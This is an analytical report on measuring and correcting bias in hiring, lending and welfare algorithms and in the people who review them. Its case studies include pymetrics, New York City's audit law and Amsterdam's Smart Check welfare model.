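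| Occupation | Women in the occupation | Women among those chosen from a balanced list | Significant bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 3.5% | 50% | No |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 5.3% | 47% | No |
| Software engineer | 19.3% | 53% | No |
| Urologist | 8.7% | 47% | Yes |
| Dermatologist | 48.9% | 45% | Yes |
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57.0% | 60% | Yes |
| Nanny | 94.0% | 58% | Yes |

Women's share was 47% for both urologists and orthopaedic surgeons, but only the result for urologists was significant, because the test uses the whole pattern of choices. Six people chose no female urologists, when chance would produce one or two such people. For obstetrician-gynaecologists, 16 people chose four women. Many explained that they expected their friend to prefer a female doctor.

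Participants' choices mostly preserved the correction. When a list had equal numbers of male and female plumbers, they recommended men and women equally often, even though hardly any real plumbers are women. But changing the list did not remove firm preferences about who should do a job. Female participants still over-selected female obstetrician-gynaecologists and nannies, whether the list was 25% or 75% female.

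When women made up three-quarters of the dermatologists or urologists on the list, male participants chose fewer of them than an unbiased person would have. A mitigation layer that over-represents a group to compensate for prejudice could therefore lose part of its benefit.

A finding of "no significant bias" does not rule out small biases. With 100 participants and a balanced list, chance alone typically moves women's share of the choices by about two percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a bias of that size. In some occupations, male and female participants also had opposite preferences that cancelled out, which would not happen at a company whose recruiters are mostly of one sex.

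Peng and colleagues observed that bias was rare in people's first choices and appeared when they had to choose four candidates. They suggest that people look for the best-qualified candidate first and fall back on stereotypes as the task gets harder. Their figures for obstetrician-gynaecologists do not fit this explanation well, because women were 59% of first choices and 60% of all four choices. The first-choice result may have missed statistical significance only because it rested on a quarter as many choices.

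The participants also had less reason than real recruiters to pass over candidates, because the researchers had made the profiles similar in quality. A layer that reorders a real list sometimes moves a lower-scoring candidate up, and a recruiter may reject that candidate on merit, out of prejudice or because of the score itself. The experiment suggests that most people will accept a balanced list of equally good candidates, but it did not test what they do when balance and apparent merit conflict.

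### What the successful reviewers had

Reviewers need authority to override the software, but they may not use it, and authority does not explain why they helped in some places and not in others. Participants in both experiments on biased advice made the final choice without needing permission. Allegheny's screeners were less free to override the software but still caught some wrong scores.

Time may matter more, because the pressure of real résumé screening can push people towards stereotypes and shortcuts. Wilson and colleagues set the four-minute limit to imitate that pressure. But more time would have helped their participants little, because nothing in the résumés would have shown that the advice was wrong. The European professionals said they cared more about choosing correctly than quickly, and they still did no better than chance.

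The clearest difference between the field cases and the experiments is that Allegheny's screeners and Jobindex's recruiters could consult independent information beyond the software's output, whereas reviewers in both experiments had only the facts on the screen. If a company shows its reviewers only the software's score and inputs, its setup is much more like the experiments.

Judges had independent information too, and in Kentucky the racial gap still widened, so information alone is not enough.

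People who review one application at a time, like the hospital doctors who saw one patient at a time, can catch individual mistakes more easily than a consistent bias against a group. They may still catch a bias that matches a familiar stereotype, as some of the Washington participants' choices suggest.

None of these studies varied time, information and authority separately while keeping everything else the same. The explanation fits the results, but the settings also differed in the kind of decision, the reviewers' experience and the consequences they faced for mistakes.

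### Measuring a reviewer's bias

The EDPS calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. To meet this standard, an organisation would have to assess its reviewers' decisions as well as its software's. That is difficult because the organisation rarely knows what the right decision would have been.

Researchers can avoid the problem in an experiment by making candidates equally qualified or by recording their performance in advance. A company usually has only the recruiter's decisions and the applicants' groups. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024) explain in *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* that this information is not enough to measure the recruiter's bias. Correct decisions can produce unequal selection rates, which is a familiar problem, but biased decisions can also produce equal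 ones. For example, a recruiter who has to interview a fixed share of minority candidates could deliberately choose weak ones, and the selection rates would not show the bias.

Comparing error rates would be more informative, but it requires a set of decisions that the company trusts. Dong and colleagues suggest asking senior recruiters to assess a small pool of candidates in depth, without time pressure. This is expensive, and the recruiter whose bias the company wants to measure will usually have assessed different people.

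Their method gets around this by training a machine-learning model on a recruiter's past decisions. The model tends to reproduce whatever bias those decisions contain. Training can also add bias, so the method applies a post-processing correction that removes this added bias and leaves the recruiter's. It then uses the trusted assessments as a standard for estimating whether the recruiter makes more mistakes about one group than another. In tests with several kinds of data and bias, the method did as well as the alternatives or better.

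The result depends on who is on the panel. Dong and colleagues warn against using the majority opinion of ordinary recruiters as the standard, because a whole group can share the same prejudice. Senior recruiters with plenty of time can share it too, and the method would then count a biased recruiter as fair.

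## Whether a layer can detect the discrimination

A computer can calculate hiring software's selection ratio in seconds, but the ratio means little as a measure of bias unless the company knows which group each applicant belongs to, has enough applicants to rule out chance, and compares people who wanted the same job. To compare error rates, the company also needs a reliable record of which applicants were suitable.

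### Estimating race and sex

American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but generally bars them from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages. Lenders and regulators therefore estimate it. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) write in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that regulators relied on such estimates in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and that Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers also provide for them. Meta uses estimated race to adjust who sees certain adverts.

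The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone is either Black or white, and that half the people with an applicant's surname are Black. Her neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. BISG multiplies each group's surname and neighbourhood figures, giving 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for Black and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for white. The estimated chance that she is Black is 1.5 out of a total of 2, or 75%.

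BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, works only if people's surnames are unrelated to where they live within each racial group. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that broad categories can break this assumption. For example, the census counts people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent as Asian, although they tend to have different surnames and live in different places. An extended version also uses first names. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) discusses both versions for measuring bias at LinkedIn and notes that BISG reportedly performs worse for younger people.

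Estimating sex from a first name is simpler. An analyst looks up what share of people with that name are women and labels the applicant accordingly. The Jobindex study inferred gender from first names when candidates had not stated it. The method works poorly for names that men and women share, and for names missing from the reference list, which will often be foreign. An audit that leaves out people with these names could miss some of the applicants most exposed to discrimination.

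### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Even random mistakes in the group labels change the measured ratio. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, the system selects 84% of group A and 60% of group B, a ratio of 0.71. Suppose an auditor has to estimate group membership and mislabels a random fifth of each group. The people labelled B are then 400 from B and 100 from A. The system selects 64.8% of them and 79.2% of those labelled A. The ratio rises to 0.82, so the system passes the four-fifths test although no decision has changed.

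Mistakes in estimating race are not random in practice, as Xin and colleagues found using the records of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. The version of BISG that includes first names labelled about 81% of the voters correctly, but labelled 32% of the Black voters as white. Xin and colleagues then matched each voter with the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. By stated race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. With the estimated labels, the gap was $3.42, whereas labelling mistakes unrelated to price would have shrunk it to $1.71.

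The estimate was too high because the labels and the premiums both depended on location. BISG tends to label a Black voter in a mostly white area as white, and a white voter in a mostly Black area as Black. If premiums are higher in the mostly Black areas, the first mistake removes a low premium from the group labelled Black and the second adds a high one. The estimate was still too high with controls for age, sex and local economic conditions ($2.27 instead of $1.74). However, the premiums in this study varied only by postcode, age and sex, so location probably affected them more than it affects the prices real drivers pay.

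McCartan and colleagues found a large error in the opposite direction in a common method that counts each person partly in each group instead of assigning them to one. Suppose ten applicants named Smith live in one neighbourhood, five of them Black and five white, and a bank approves only the white ones. BISG gives all ten a 50% chance of being Black, so each counts as half a Black applicant and half a white one. Both groups then appear to have a 50% approval rate, which hides the discrimination.

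In North Carolina, this method estimated the difference between Black and white voters' rates of registering as Democrats at 24.1 percentage points, when the true difference was 54.6. McCartan and colleagues developed a correction that raised the estimate to 48.5 points. The correction assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, surnames have no connection with the outcome. That may be reasonable for party registration, but it is not reasonable when a recruiter rejects people because of their names, so the correction could fail in the kind of case that résumé experiments have documented.

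*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites a study of small-business loans by Greenwald and colleagues. The researchers found a racial gap in approvals of 1.4 percentage points when they estimated race with BISG, which uses surnames and addresses, and 2.3 points when they estimated it from images of the applicants. Fisher and colleagues, who work for the software company Stratyfy, recommend a different statistical method that can use surnames alone. In a partly simulated test on mortgage data from Los Angeles, it reduced the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2.

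More accurate labels would not necessarily solve the problem. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG mislabels 15.1% of Florida voters and often labels members of racial minorities in affluent areas as white. Those people are probably more likely than average to get a loan, so an auditor needs to consider which people the method mislabels as well as how many. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of one American lender's personal loans, acknowledges that because it estimated race, the real gaps may be larger than the ones it reports. If a company finds no gap using estimated race, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

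### Using sensitive data in the European Union

Asking people is more reliable, but European privacy law generally prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so employers can study those under the ordinary privacy rules.

Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act originally made an exception that let companies developing high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and put a wider exception in a new Article 4a. The new exception also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems, if the bias could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The regulation gives the example of tools that assess applications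 for public permits, where bias could stop some groups from accessing a service.

An organisation may use the exception only if it cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict who can see the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and record why using it was necessary. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the normal retention period ends, whichever comes first. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 keeping the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary, and the final text does so.

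These conditions suit an occasional internal audit better than a permanent correction. A layer that sets a different threshold for each ethnic group would need data on every new applicant's ethnicity, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete that data. The ban on access by other parties, if read literally, could also obstruct outside auditors. Article 4a does not oblige the organisations it newly covers to look for bias, and it does not oblige anyone to answer questions about their ethnicity.

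### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose an employer selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, a ratio of 0.8. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to distinguish this gap from chance:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the groups' true rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap when it is real. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, which rounds up to 385 people in each group, or 770 in total.

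If the employer wants to compare a subgroup that makes up 5% of applicants, such as Black women, with a group that makes up half, it needs about 4,200 applicants, roughly 208 of them in the subgroup. This comes from solving 0.25/(0.5N) + 0.24/(0.05N) = 0.01/7.84, where N is the total number of applicants. The employer needs many more applicants for jobs that few people get.

| Selection rates | Applicants needed, two equal groups | Applicants needed, subgroup of 5% |
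|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 770 | about 4,200 |
| 10% and 8% | about 6,400 | about 32,400 |

These numbers are enough to show that a gap exists, but not that the ratio is below 0.8. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, the observed ratio will be above 0.8 about half the time, however many people apply. Comparing false positive rates takes more applicants, because only the suitable people in each group count. If half of each group is suitable, the employer needs twice as many.

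An employer that hires a few dozen people a year will struggle to detect discrimination from its own figures. It can combine several years or several jobs to get a larger sample, but combining jobs can hide a gap between groups.

### A hiring tool that passed on average

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford and two other American universities, shows how much an average can hide. It uses data from pymetrics, whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of other people in its database, then used the model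 to decide whether to recommend each applicant.

Across all the applications, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the Black and white rates, was 0.90, well above four-fifths, and pymetrics' own researchers had earlier published a similar result.

But nobody applies to all 1,746 positions, and a high recommendation rate for one job doesn't help a Black applicant who wanted another. Suppose a tool recommends 70% of white and 45% of Black applicants for one job, and 50% of white and 70% of Black applicants for a second. If both jobs attract the same number of applicants from each group, the overall rates are 60% and 57.5%, a ratio of 0.96, even though the ratio for the first job is only 0.64.

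Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. They counted a gap as adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
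| Further applications the software would have recommended at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The positions with adverse impact were a tenth of those tested but received a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Even grouping positions by broad occupation hid the adverse impact in almost every occupation, except architecture and engineering.

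When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will fail by chance, so the figures in the table include a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without the correction, 17.6% of the positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. The study probably missed other cases, since about 60% of applicants had not stated their race. The average position received 2,404 applications, which implies about 86 from Black and 342 from white applicants who stated their race. With those numbers, a test would detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40% only about four times in ten.

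In a study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Gaps appeared among real applicants anyway, and Bommasani and colleagues could not establish why because they could not see how pymetrics developed its models.

They also had no independent record of how good the applicants were, so they could calculate selection rates but not error rates. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the rejected Black applicants would have done the job well, or whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. Employers also lack this record for the people they reject, and even a complete record can mislead, as patients' costs did in the health-care case.

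Looking at the process as a whole can hide gaps in the same way. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But women were shortlisted at 0.786 times the rate of men for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 times the rate for full-time jobs. Women and men also ended up with different salaries within 15 of 20 sectors. Counting hires would not reveal this, because a part-time job counts the same as a full-time one.

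Other harm can be found only by comparing decisions across employers, which no employer can do from its own records. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Some companies used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by any other that used it.

### New York City's audit law

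New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers covered by Local Law 144 must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate selection rates and ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. They must publish a summary and tell candidates that they use the software. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. None of these duties requires an employer to correct any gap the audit finds.

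The law would not necessarily have exposed the gaps at pymetrics. A vendor can give an auditor historical data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example seems to merge this data across positions and even employers. The rules also let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). In a pool of 3.4 million applicants, that could exclude a group of more than 67,000 people, far more than a statistical test needs. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum percentage. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

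Employers can also avoid the audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer can say that its recruiters weigh the score along with everything else and conclude that the law does not apply. The University of Washington experiment suggests that people in that position may still follow biased recommendations closely.

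Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen in the law's first six months. *Applied and Filtered* cites Wright and colleagues (2024), who found that only 5% of 391 employers had posted one. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other 95% broke the law, because they cannot tell which of them use a tool that it covers. Of the posted audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.8. These audits may not be representative of hiring software in general, since an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law does not apply.

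The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to send the complaint to the employer.

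The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It agreed to 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Most applicants cannot know that a tool's ratio is poor or that an employer should have published an audit, so relying on their complaints will miss most violations.

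### Choosing which decisions people should review

An employer can learn from a failed audit that a group is doing badly, but not which rejections to reconsider. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a layer that examines decisions one at a time and passes the suspicious ones to a person. The layer changes an applicant's protected characteristics, and any inputs the auditor has listed as proxies, to those of the advantaged group, then runs the model again. If a rejected applicant would now be accepted, Barach classes the rejection as harmful. In one example, a person's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

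The software also ranks decisions by how much the score changed. In the main test, reviewing the top 5% of decisions would have found 55% of the people with harmful rejections. Reviewing 5% chosen either at random or by membership in a disadvantaged group would have found 6%.

Barach used real American census records rather than hiring data, and treated an income above $50,000 as if an employer had put the person forward. He trained a simple model to predict this from education, working hours, type of employment, sex, race and whether the person was over 40. A second test used the COMPAS records. In the main test, about 132 of the 14,653 decisions (0.9%) were harmful rejections. A reviewer who checked the top 5% would have read about 733 files and found roughly 73 of the harmful rejections.

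The comparison with random review is less informative than it looks, because Barach defined a harmful rejection by the same rerun that produced the ranking. The rerun had already identified all 132 harmful rejections, so a reviewer could have found every one by reading 0.9% of the files. The test included no independent record of who had suffered discrimination, so it doesn't establish that these were the people who had.

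The rerun changed the outcome of 8% of decisions, and most of the people it flagged had been accepted and would now be rejected. It is unclear why giving people the characteristics of an advantaged group so often lowered their scores. Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below four-fifths. Barach attributes the remaining gap to differences between the sexes in education and working hours, which the method treats as merit.

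Many hiring tools do not use sex or race directly, which makes it harder to test for bias by changing those attributes and comparing the scores. An auditor has to decide which inputs are proxies, and an input such as years of experience can indicate both age and ability. The test can also miss bias caused by a flawed target, the outcome the model is trained to predict. The health-care algorithm did not use race, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score, and the test would have found no bias unless the auditor had listed other inputs as proxies.

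Even so, a list like Barach's could give reviewers evidence of bias that they can't get from reading one application at a time, because it would show which characteristics had lowered an applicant's score and by how much. Barach did not test whether reviewers would make better decisions with this information.

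## Whether a correction holds once the system is in use

Barach tested his audit on old records, as researchers do with most bias layers. A correction that closes a gap in old records may not close it among next year's applicants, because the people a system is used on can differ from those it was built or tested on. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

*Applied and Filtered* notes that few independent researchers have evaluated public-sector systems in use. Amsterdam is an unusually complete example. The city built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, corrected it for bias, and then tried it on real applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how its journalists followed the model from training to pilot. Privacy law stopped the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the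 journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Other agencies had less to share, and Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

### What Smart Check was meant to do

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city hoped that its model, Smart Check, would eventually take over the initial screening from caseworkers, sending fewer people to investigators and finding more of the applications with serious errors.

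Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had marked more than half of these as "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so two investigators could have marked the same case differently.

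The city chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that was wrongly flagged (the false positive share), because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. It rejected the share of flags that were wrong because it thought this reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

### The first model and the caseworkers

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

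The city then measured its caseworkers' bias too, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Converted to numbers per 1,000 people in each group, they show how much depends on the measure:

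| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged ÷ everyone) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that are wrong (wrongly flagged ÷ flagged) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the city's measure but Dutch applicants worse by the measure the city rejected, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

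The false positive rate, which counts only people who did not deserve investigation, was 25.9% for Dutch applicants and 43.9% for non-Dutch ones. Dividing each group's false positive share by this rate shows that about 53% of the Dutch group and 40% of the non-Dutch group did not deserve investigation. This difference creates a weakness in the city's target. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant who did not deserve investigation would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged (15/40), compared with 28% for a Dutch one (15/53).

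### How the city reweighted the data

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting its training examples. The standard method compares the number of examples in each combination of group and outcome with the number expected if group and outcome were unrelated. In an invented set of 1,000 past cases, half Western and half non-Western, investigators marked 200 of the Western cases and 300 of the non-Western ones for investigation. If nationality made no difference, they would have marked 250 in each group.

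| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

With these weights, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so the retrained model is less likely to treat inputs that are common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions.

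In the city's tests, the correction gave the retrained model almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch ones. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a government database called the Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

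But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents had a higher false positive rate than other applicants before reweighting, and the gap grew afterward. The city later said its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. De Zwart, a digital rights advocate, had warned officials that a model could look fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

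### Does fixing one measure always worsen another?

Reweighting also widened the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports says that reducing bias by one definition will "always" increase it by another, and considers this mathematically guaranteed when the groups' true rates differ.

The first model's figures show that this is wrong. If the city had cancelled a random tenth of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, flags per 1,000 people would have fallen from 530 to 477, and wrongful flags from 177 to 159. A third of the flags would still have been wrong, so the gap on that measure would have stayed the same. The gaps in the flag rate, the false positive share and the false positive rate would all have narrowed. About 35 more applications with problems would have gone unflagged.

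Better information could also have narrowed the remaining gap if it had helped the model find more of the Dutch applications worth investigating without adding wrongful flags. The impossibility theorem generally rules out full equality on all the measures at once, but it doesn't mean that improving one measure always makes another worse. Amsterdam's reweighting did have that effect, but a different correction might not have.

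### The pilot

In the live pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, which wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Both gaps had reversed since the first test and now matched the direction of the caseworkers' bias. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, but the Algorithm Register gives April to July.

The model also failed at its main task. It sent more people for investigation than the old process did, and its flags were hardly more likely to be correct.

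A flag did not automatically lead to an investigation. According to the Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee first checked whether the application warranted one, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision. Staff also received training on automation bias. A wrongly flagged applicant might therefore have faced nothing more than the first employee's check. The published gaps cover only the model's flags, so the gaps in actual investigations could have been larger or smaller.

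In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. De Koning, the project manager, had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model.

In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee that represents people on benefits, had asked the city to stop the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the algorithm was disproportionate. The council objected to the system's aim, so correcting its bias would not have answered the objection. But stopping the pilot returned the decision to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told MIT Technology Review that this was "a bit like no decision".

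### Why the bias might have reversed

The city had not corrected for sex, and men still fared worse than women in the test after reweighting. In the pilot, women fared worse. The nationality correction cannot easily explain this reversal, because it was already in place during the test. Something else must have changed between the test and the pilot, unless the gap was due to chance.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. The model was trained on cases in which more than half the people deserved investigation, so its scores would have been too high for ordinary applicants. As a rough illustration, suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance among training cases, half of whom deserved investigation, but only 7% of ordinary applicants did. Multiplying the odds of 0.56/0.44 by 0.07/0.93 corrects for the difference and gives a chance of about 9%. A low threshold explains the extra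 investigations well. It doesn't explain why women and Dutch nationals were affected by more of the mistakes, though a model that treats groups equally at one threshold may not do so at another.

Distribution shift could change which groups bear a model's mistakes. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study a form in which each group's base rate changes but, within each group, people with the same true outcome still look the same to the model. They prove that a fixed model's error rates then stay constant within each group, while the share of people it flags and the share of those flags that are correct can change. For example, a hospital model with equal error rates across groups could keep them even if a disease became more common in one group.

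Amsterdam's measure would not have the same protection, because the false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that does not deserve investigation, and so changes whenever that proportion does. But a simple fall in base rates probably did not cause the reversal. In the example above, with 15% of each group wrongly flagged, the false positive rates were 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for others. If 90% of each group in the pilot had not deserved investigation, the shares would have become about 25% and 34%, leaving non-Dutch applicants worse off, which is the opposite of what happened in the pilot.

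A different kind of shift is more plausible, because the training cases were people the city had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. An input that separates real errors from false alarms among suspicious cases may not do so among ordinary ones. The applications in the first test also dated from the pandemic, when different people may have needed welfare. The theorem does not cover changes like these, because people with the same true outcome would no longer have the same pattern of inputs.

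The labels are another possible cause, since somebody had to decide which flags were wrong. Suppose the model flags 100 of 500 women and 100 of 500 men, and 60 flags in each group are mistakes. If staff are slightly readier to clear women, they might record 66 mistakes among the women and 54 among the men. The model would then seem to wrongly flag women 22% more often, although it wrongly flagged equal numbers of each. Staff in the pilot may have applied a different standard from the experts in the first test, because the staff were handling real cases and the experts' verdicts had no consequences.

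Chance is also hard to exclude. If the 1,600 applications came equally from women and men, the strength of the evidence depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged:

| Wrongly flagged: women | Wrongly flagged: men | How often chance alone would produce a gap this large |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9% | 18% |
| 16.5% | 13.5% | 9% |
| 22% | 18% | 5% |

The city also compared several characteristics, which made it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance. Lighthouse Reports gives no significance test for the 22% figure.

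None of these explanations accounts for everything. The threshold was probably too low, and some kind of distribution shift seems likely, but the reversal between men and women could be partly or wholly chance. The pilot does show that the city's earlier test was not reliable evidence that the model would treat people equally.

### What the city would have needed to measure

A longer trial could have settled some of this. With wrongful flag rates of 16.5% for women and 13.5% for men, the sample-size formula used earlier gives a requirement of about 2,200 people of each sex, or 4,400 overall. The pilot covered roughly a third of that. At the same pace, the 12 months de Koning wanted would have brought in about 6,400 applications.

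Continuing the live pilot would have put more people at risk of an unjustified investigation. The city could have avoided this by running the model in the background while caseworkers made the decisions, as it did in 2022, which would also have let it compare the two. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could no longer make that comparison. MIT Technology Review describes a person reviewing each application at the same time, but a reviewer who has already seen the model's flag does not provide an independent comparison.

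The city also needed to investigate a random sample of applications, including ones nobody had flagged, to estimate how many people in each group deserved investigation and how many of them the model missed. It seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter drafted for the city council in 2024, describes a plan to add random checks to those prompted by suspicious signs, to find out whether bias affects enforcement.

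Asiaee and Aryan propose a less demanding method for organisations that cannot wait for outcomes. It estimates each group's new base rate from recent applicants' inputs, corrects the scores and sets new thresholds to equalise flag rates. This could have helped with a threshold that was too low. But the method assumes that only base rates have changed, and the organisation must know every applicant's group.

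Even without any shift, checking fairness against a model's predictions can mislead an organisation. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) used real income data to test a correction that equalised predicted outcomes between groups. The gap disappeared on every measure available at decision time, but about a third of it remained in the true outcomes. The paper also shows that more data would not solve the problem.

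### Adjusting thresholds in hospitals

Amsterdam had built its own model and could retrain it, but a hospital that buys a model usually cannot. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of treatment for opioid addiction, recommends reweighting when an organisation can retrain its model and adjusting thresholds when it cannot.

A team that presented at a health technology conference in March 2026 took the second approach. According to HIMSS's *Equitable Healthcare* (2026), the conference's summary of the session, the team worked with two commercial models in electronic health records, one that predicted emergency visits for asthma and one that predicted unplanned hospital readmissions. The team compared false negative rates, here the share of patients who went on to need care but got no alert, by race or ethnicity, sex, language and insurance.

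The team tested two post-processing methods and found that adjusting thresholds worked better. It significantly reduced the gaps while maintaining the models' accuracy and the number of alerts. The summary is weak evidence of how much patients gained, because it does not give the size of the gaps before or after, or the exact effect on accuracy. Since the documentation for existing tools was sparse and out of date, the team wrote its own software and published it with a guide for other hospitals with little money.

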